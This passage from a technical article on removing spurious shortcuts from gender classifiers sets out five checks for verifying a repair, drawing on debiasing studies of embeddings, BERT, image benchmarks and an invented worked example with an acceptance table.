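The same averaging can repair the invented Model B, which got both conflict cases wrong. For "she", the model gave "woman" a probability of 95.3% with "kitchen" and 40.1% with "car", an average of 67.7%. For "he", the figures were 64.6% and 5.7%, an average of 35.2%. Both averages are on the correct side of 50%, so with these averages Model B would label all four sentences correctly.

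But this only works for a shortcut that the user knows about and can edit. If "apron" also affects the output, averaging over "kitchen" and "car" doesn't remove its influence. Ten suspect words with two versions each would need 1,024 versions of a sentence to cover every combination, and a shortcut based on topic or style may have no clear alternative version. Using the model's own weights also requires access to the probabilities of the input words, which many commercial services don't provide.

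The quality of the edits also matters. Matton and colleagues used one large language model to change every sign of a person's gender, including names inside email addresses, and another to check the result. They left out paralegals' biographies for which the editor couldn't produce acceptable male, female and neutral versions. The results therefore apply to texts that a strong language model can edit cleanly, and a user with a weaker editor or texts that are harder to edit should expect weaker results.

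## Checking that the removal worked

A repaired classifier can still fail in several ways that a single accuracy figure does not show. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that researchers usually measure accuracy on data without the shortcut, and only sometimes compare how much the model relies on the shortcut before and after the repair. The checks below go beyond these two measurements.

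| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the crossed test with context words and sentence frames that played no part in the repair | The classifier relies on other words, such as "apron" instead of "kitchen" |
| 2. Test the target signal in a neutral context | The classifier now ignores "she" |
| 3. Report every label and group separately | Opposite errors cancel, or a small group's errors vanish in the average |
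| 4. Compare accuracy on ordinary text before and after | The repair has damaged the classifier in general |
| 5. Try to predict the test set's labels from its context words alone | The test set has shortcuts of its own |

### New words and new frames

If developers used "kitchen" and "car" in the repair, the crossed test should now use words such as "apron" and "wrench", in frames that the repair didn't include. These words might cause more errors than before. One reason, which the survey mentions, is that training a model to stop using one shortcut can lead it to use another. In that case, the effect of "apron" on the log-odds grows.

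The second reason is that the repaired word may have been cancelling out another shortcut. Suppose a classifier has weights of −0.5 for "widower", +1 for "apron" and −1 for "car". "The widower left an apron in the car" has log-odds of −0.5 for "woman", so the classifier correctly outputs "man". If a repair reduces the weight of "car" to zero, the log-odds rise to +0.5 and the classifier wrongly outputs "woman", although the weight of "apron" hasn't changed. Comparing the log-odds shift for "apron" before and after the repair shows which of the two reasons applies.

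In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) worked out when this second kind of failure occurs in linear classifiers and then looked for it in image classifiers. One experiment used photographs of water and land birds in which the background and a watermark usually matched the type of bird. Retraining on pictures with random backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Retraining with random watermarks instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds and to 85.8% with random watermarks, and it reached 98.2% when Alavi randomised both.

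The effect was much larger in an experiment on pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted shortcuts, such as a coloured border. Repairing four of the shortcuts gave no protection against the other four, and accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on pictures in which only the unrepaired ones were misleading.

The same experiment shows why the crossed test should record log-odds. With eight shortcuts pointing the same way, changing one rarely changed the label because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed labels found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test based on log-odds found all eight.

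### Repairs that pass their own test

Some of the clearest evidence for testing with new words comes from word embeddings. Two well-known methods were meant to remove gender from the embeddings of gender-neutral words such as "nurse". Both measured gender along a single direction, the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she". One set each neutral word's position along that direction to zero. The other trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in one number, which users could then drop. Both methods substantially reduced the bias by their own measure.

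Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested the repaired embeddings in other ways. They took the 500 words with the strongest male associations and the 500 with the strongest female associations in the original embeddings, leaving out words like "father" that state gender. An algorithm with no information about gender then sorted the repaired embeddings of these words into two clusters. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words with the first method and 85.6% with the second, compared with almost 100% before the repairs. A classifier trained on 1,000 strongly associated words also predicted the associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy for the first method and 96.5% for the second.

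The methods had changed how each word related to "he" and "she" but left most other similarities in place. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A gender classifier built on these embeddings could learn a link between nurses and women from its training sentences and extend it to receptionists.

Some of this clustering is legitimate, since nurses and caregivers do similar work. George, Chew and Needell, in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, point out that nobody knows how far apart such words should be. They therefore tested particular stereotypes, using an effect size for which zero means no association. When they swapped gendered words in the text used to train the embeddings, the link between science and masculine words went from 0.89 to −0.62, reversing the stereotype. But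 the link between science and stereotypically masculine adjectives hardly changed, from 1.29 to 1.35. Testing only with gendered words, the ones the method swapped, would have missed this second link.

In *How Far Can It Go?* (2023), Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues extended the work to BERT and a related model, ALBERT. They compared three repairs using two common measures of bias, one based on similarities between embeddings and the other on the probabilities of gendered words in sentences such as "___ is a doctor". On BERT, one repair greatly reduced bias by the first measure but increased it by the second. Another repair had the opposite results.

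They also trained a probe on gender-defining words and applied it to stereotyped ones such as "nurse" and "engineer". After one repair to ALBERT, the probe was less confident but almost as accurate as before. A later classifier could still use the weakened association between these words and gender by giving it more weight.

Finally, Tokpo and colleagues trained occupation classifiers on the repaired models. None of the three repairs alone significantly narrowed the gap in how often the classifiers recognised women and men in the same occupation. Deleting or swapping gendered words in the classifiers' own training data helped more. Developers who start from a language model that somebody else has "debiased" should therefore test the finished classifier as if the model had not been repaired.

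### The target signal on its own

A classifier that gives "woman" a probability of 50% for every sentence has a context effect of zero, so it would appear to have no shortcuts. The second check catches this by measuring how much the log-odds change between "She was cleaning the hallway" and "He was cleaning the hallway". Developers should repeat it with gendered nouns, names and explicit statements of gender, because a repair can damage the classifier's response to one kind of signal and leave the others intact. If a gender swap skipped names, the classifier may respond correctly to "she" but not respond to "Emma".

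Faulty edits are one way to lose the target signal. Suppose software meant only to replace "kitchen" with "garage" also changes "she" to "he" but keeps the label "woman". The classifier then learns from that sentence that the pronoun is unreliable. Alavi created the same fault in the bird photographs by pasting in a bird of the other type without changing the label. When the repair covered only the background, putting this fault in 5% of the training pictures cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The fault also reduced how often the classifier followed the bird in test pictures with a swapped bird, from 90% to 18%.

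Inspecting a sample of edits by hand reduces this risk, but the sample has to be fairly large. If a reviewer finds no faults in 50 edits, the true fault rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, which is more than the rate that caused this damage. It takes about 300 faultless edits to bring that limit down to 1%.

### Each label and group

Averages can make a repair look better than it is, as in the film-review experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues, where actors' names acted as shortcuts. They measured sensitivity to the names as the drop in accuracy from unaltered reviews to the same reviews with a misleading name, averaged over positive and negative reviews. A strong invariance penalty cut this sensitivity from 18.6 percentage points to 4.9, while accuracy across all the test reviews fell from 73.9% to 70.4%.

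The table gives their results for different penalties, in percentage points apart from accuracy. The last column averages the two effects without their signs.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews | Signed average | Unsigned average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 25 | 74.0% | 16.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
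| 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 | 10.0 |

With the strongest penalty, a misleading name still reduced accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points, but it increased accuracy on positive reviews by 5.1 points. These effects partly cancel in the signed average, which makes this penalty look like the best one. The unsigned average is lowest at a penalty of 75, which also gives higher accuracy. Even at that penalty, nearly all the remaining sensitivity is in the negative reviews, so anyone using the classifier would need to see the results for negative and positive reviews separately.

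For a gender classifier, the equivalent is to report the context effect separately after "she" and after "he", along with the accuracy for each combination of label and context. A repair may help with only one of the two conflict cases, women described with male-associated words or men described with female-associated words.

### Accuracy on ordinary text

The fourth check compares the original and repaired classifiers on the kind of text they will be used for, because repairs often do some general damage. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested a range of methods on a score that combines language ability with freedom from stereotypes. Methods aimed at stereotypes about professions lowered the score for professions by an average of 3.16 points. Methods aimed at race lowered the score for race by 1.70 points and the score for professions by 3.20. A combined score can't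 show whether language ability fell or stereotyping increased, so it is better to report accuracy and reliance on stereotyped words separately.

A classifier that ignores "kitchen" can be expected to lose some accuracy, mostly on sentences with a weak target signal or none. If accuracy also falls on sentences with a clear "she" or "he", the repair has probably damaged the classifier's use of the pronoun. Measuring accuracy on the ordinary test set separately for each level of target signal distinguishes the expected loss from this damage.

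### Stereotypes that stay readable inside the model

A repair can improve a model's answers while leaving traces of the stereotype in its activations. Pearman and colleagues investigated this after finding that step-by-step reasoning improved some models' answers to questions about gender. In three Qwen models, they found that reasoning spread attention more evenly between the stereotyped and anti-stereotypical answers. They then trained probes on the activations from four layers to predict whether the model would choose the stereotyped answer, the anti-stereotypical one or "unknown".

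Most of the probes were highly accurate, with or without reasoning. Reasoning generally made them less accurate for two of the models and more accurate for the third. Pearman and colleagues conclude that gender bias remained in the activations and that reasoning had corrected it only superficially.

The probes are weak evidence for that conclusion because they predicted the model's own answer. Any model that is about to answer must represent its choice somewhere, so a probe could succeed even if the model had chosen at random. Pearman and colleagues also acknowledge that data leakage may have inflated the probes' accuracy. A more direct test would probe for the gender association itself, then remove it and check whether the answers changed.

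Finding the association with a probe does not show that a repair failed, because the association does no harm if it never affects the output. The crossed test is therefore the better guide for a classifier that nobody will modify further, provided that it includes difficult inputs, such as misspelled sentences and rare nouns, where an unused association might start to affect the output.

If other people will build on the model, however, further training can bring an unused association back into use. For example, after LEACE had erased gender from an occupation classifier's activations, refitting the classifier restored much of the gap between women and men. Developers who release a repaired language model should train a few new classifiers on it and run the checks on those.

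### Shortcuts in the test set

All these checks depend on the test set, which may contain shortcuts of its own. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four collections of photographs that researchers use to measure gender bias: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. They reduced each photograph to one feature other than the person's appearance, such as a list of the objects in it or the background with the person blacked out. They then trained classifiers to predict gender from that feature alone, using equal numbers of women and men.

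| Feature | Accuracy across the four collections |
|---|---|
| Objects | 70.6–81.3% |
| Background | 58.3–66.3% |
| Colour | 56.3–68.0% |
| Lighting | 49.9–60.1% |

Next, they tested whether these features affect bias scores. They asked models questions such as whether the person in the photograph could become a teacher. The bias score was the difference between the shares of "yes" answers for men and for women. Then they altered the photographs slightly without changing how people perceived anyone's gender. Masking 10% of the objects changed the score of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by an average of 20.1%. On COCO-gender, slightly blurring the background changed that model's score by 166%. Changes in lighting, the feature least linked to gender, mostly changed the scores by less than 10%.

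The percentages can make small changes look large. If a model answers "yes" one percentage point more often for men than for women, a shift of 1.66 points in that gap is a change of 166%. But the alterations also changed the ranking of models. On FACET, masking objects moved Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased, so a ranking based only on the original photographs would be unreliable.

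Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting a bias score together with how much it changes under such alterations. They suggest that a gap of 0.05 that typically changes by 10% is more trustworthy than a gap of 0.03 that changes by 50%. The second gap is less stable, but a 50% change would only move it to between 0.015 and 0.045, which is no worse than the first model's range of 0.045 to 0.055. Reporting the score and its change separately is more informative than combining them into a single verdict.

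For text, developers can run the partial-input baseline on the test set itself. In a properly crossed test, every context occurs equally often with each label, so context alone should predict gender no better than chance. If the score is higher, developers need to check why before calling it a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, makes a similar distinction. When a language model can answer a question after seeing only the options, the toolkit counts this as a shortcut only if the model also fails to infer the original question from them. In a gender test, a high score might come from target words left in by mistake or from frames about cleaning that occur mostly with "she", and only the second problem requires a better test set.

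### An acceptance table

Developers should set the thresholds before seeing the results. The invented example below continues with Model B, which got both conflict cases wrong. The first repair used many sentences about women with male-associated words but few about men with female-associated words. The second used equal numbers of both. All figures except those in the first and last rows come from new words and frames. In the ordinary text, 90% of the sentences fit the stereotype. Effects are in log-odds.

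| Measure | Threshold | Before | Repair 1 | Repair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context effect, words used in the repair | −0.3 to 0.3 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Context effect, new words, average | −0.3 to 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Context effect after "she" | −0.5 to 0.5 | 3.0 | −1.0 (fails) | 0.1 |
| Context effect after "he" | −0.5 to 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 (fails) | 0.3 |
| Signal effect in a neutral context | At least 4 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
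| Accuracy, "she" with female-associated words | At least 95% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Accuracy, "she" with male-associated words | At least 95% | 45% | 99% | 98% |
| Accuracy, "he" with female-associated words | At least 95% | 39% | 84% (fails) | 97% |
| Accuracy, "he" with male-associated words | At least 95% | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Average of the four groups | At least 95% | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Accuracy on ordinary text | At least 90% | 91% | 98% | 99% |

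A context effect of 0.5 would move a probability from 50% to 62%, which may be too much for someone who uses the probabilities. The threshold for ordinary text allows a loss of one point. A score of 84% is a clear failure, but a score of 94% would need to be tested on more sentences, because with 200 sentences in each group, chance can move an accuracy of 95% by about three points either way.

After Repair 1, the classifier misgenders men described with female-associated words far more often than women described with male-associated words. In 10,000 ordinary sentences, 500 would be about each group, and the classifier would misgender 80 of the men and 5 of the women. Repair 1 still passes on every average, because its context effects after "she" and "he" have opposite signs and nearly cancel, and its accuracy on ordinary text rises by seven points.

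The obvious next step is to add more sentences about men in kitchens and train again. If the developers choose those sentences based on which test words failed, then words like "apron" and "wrench" have influenced the training data, so the next test needs new words.
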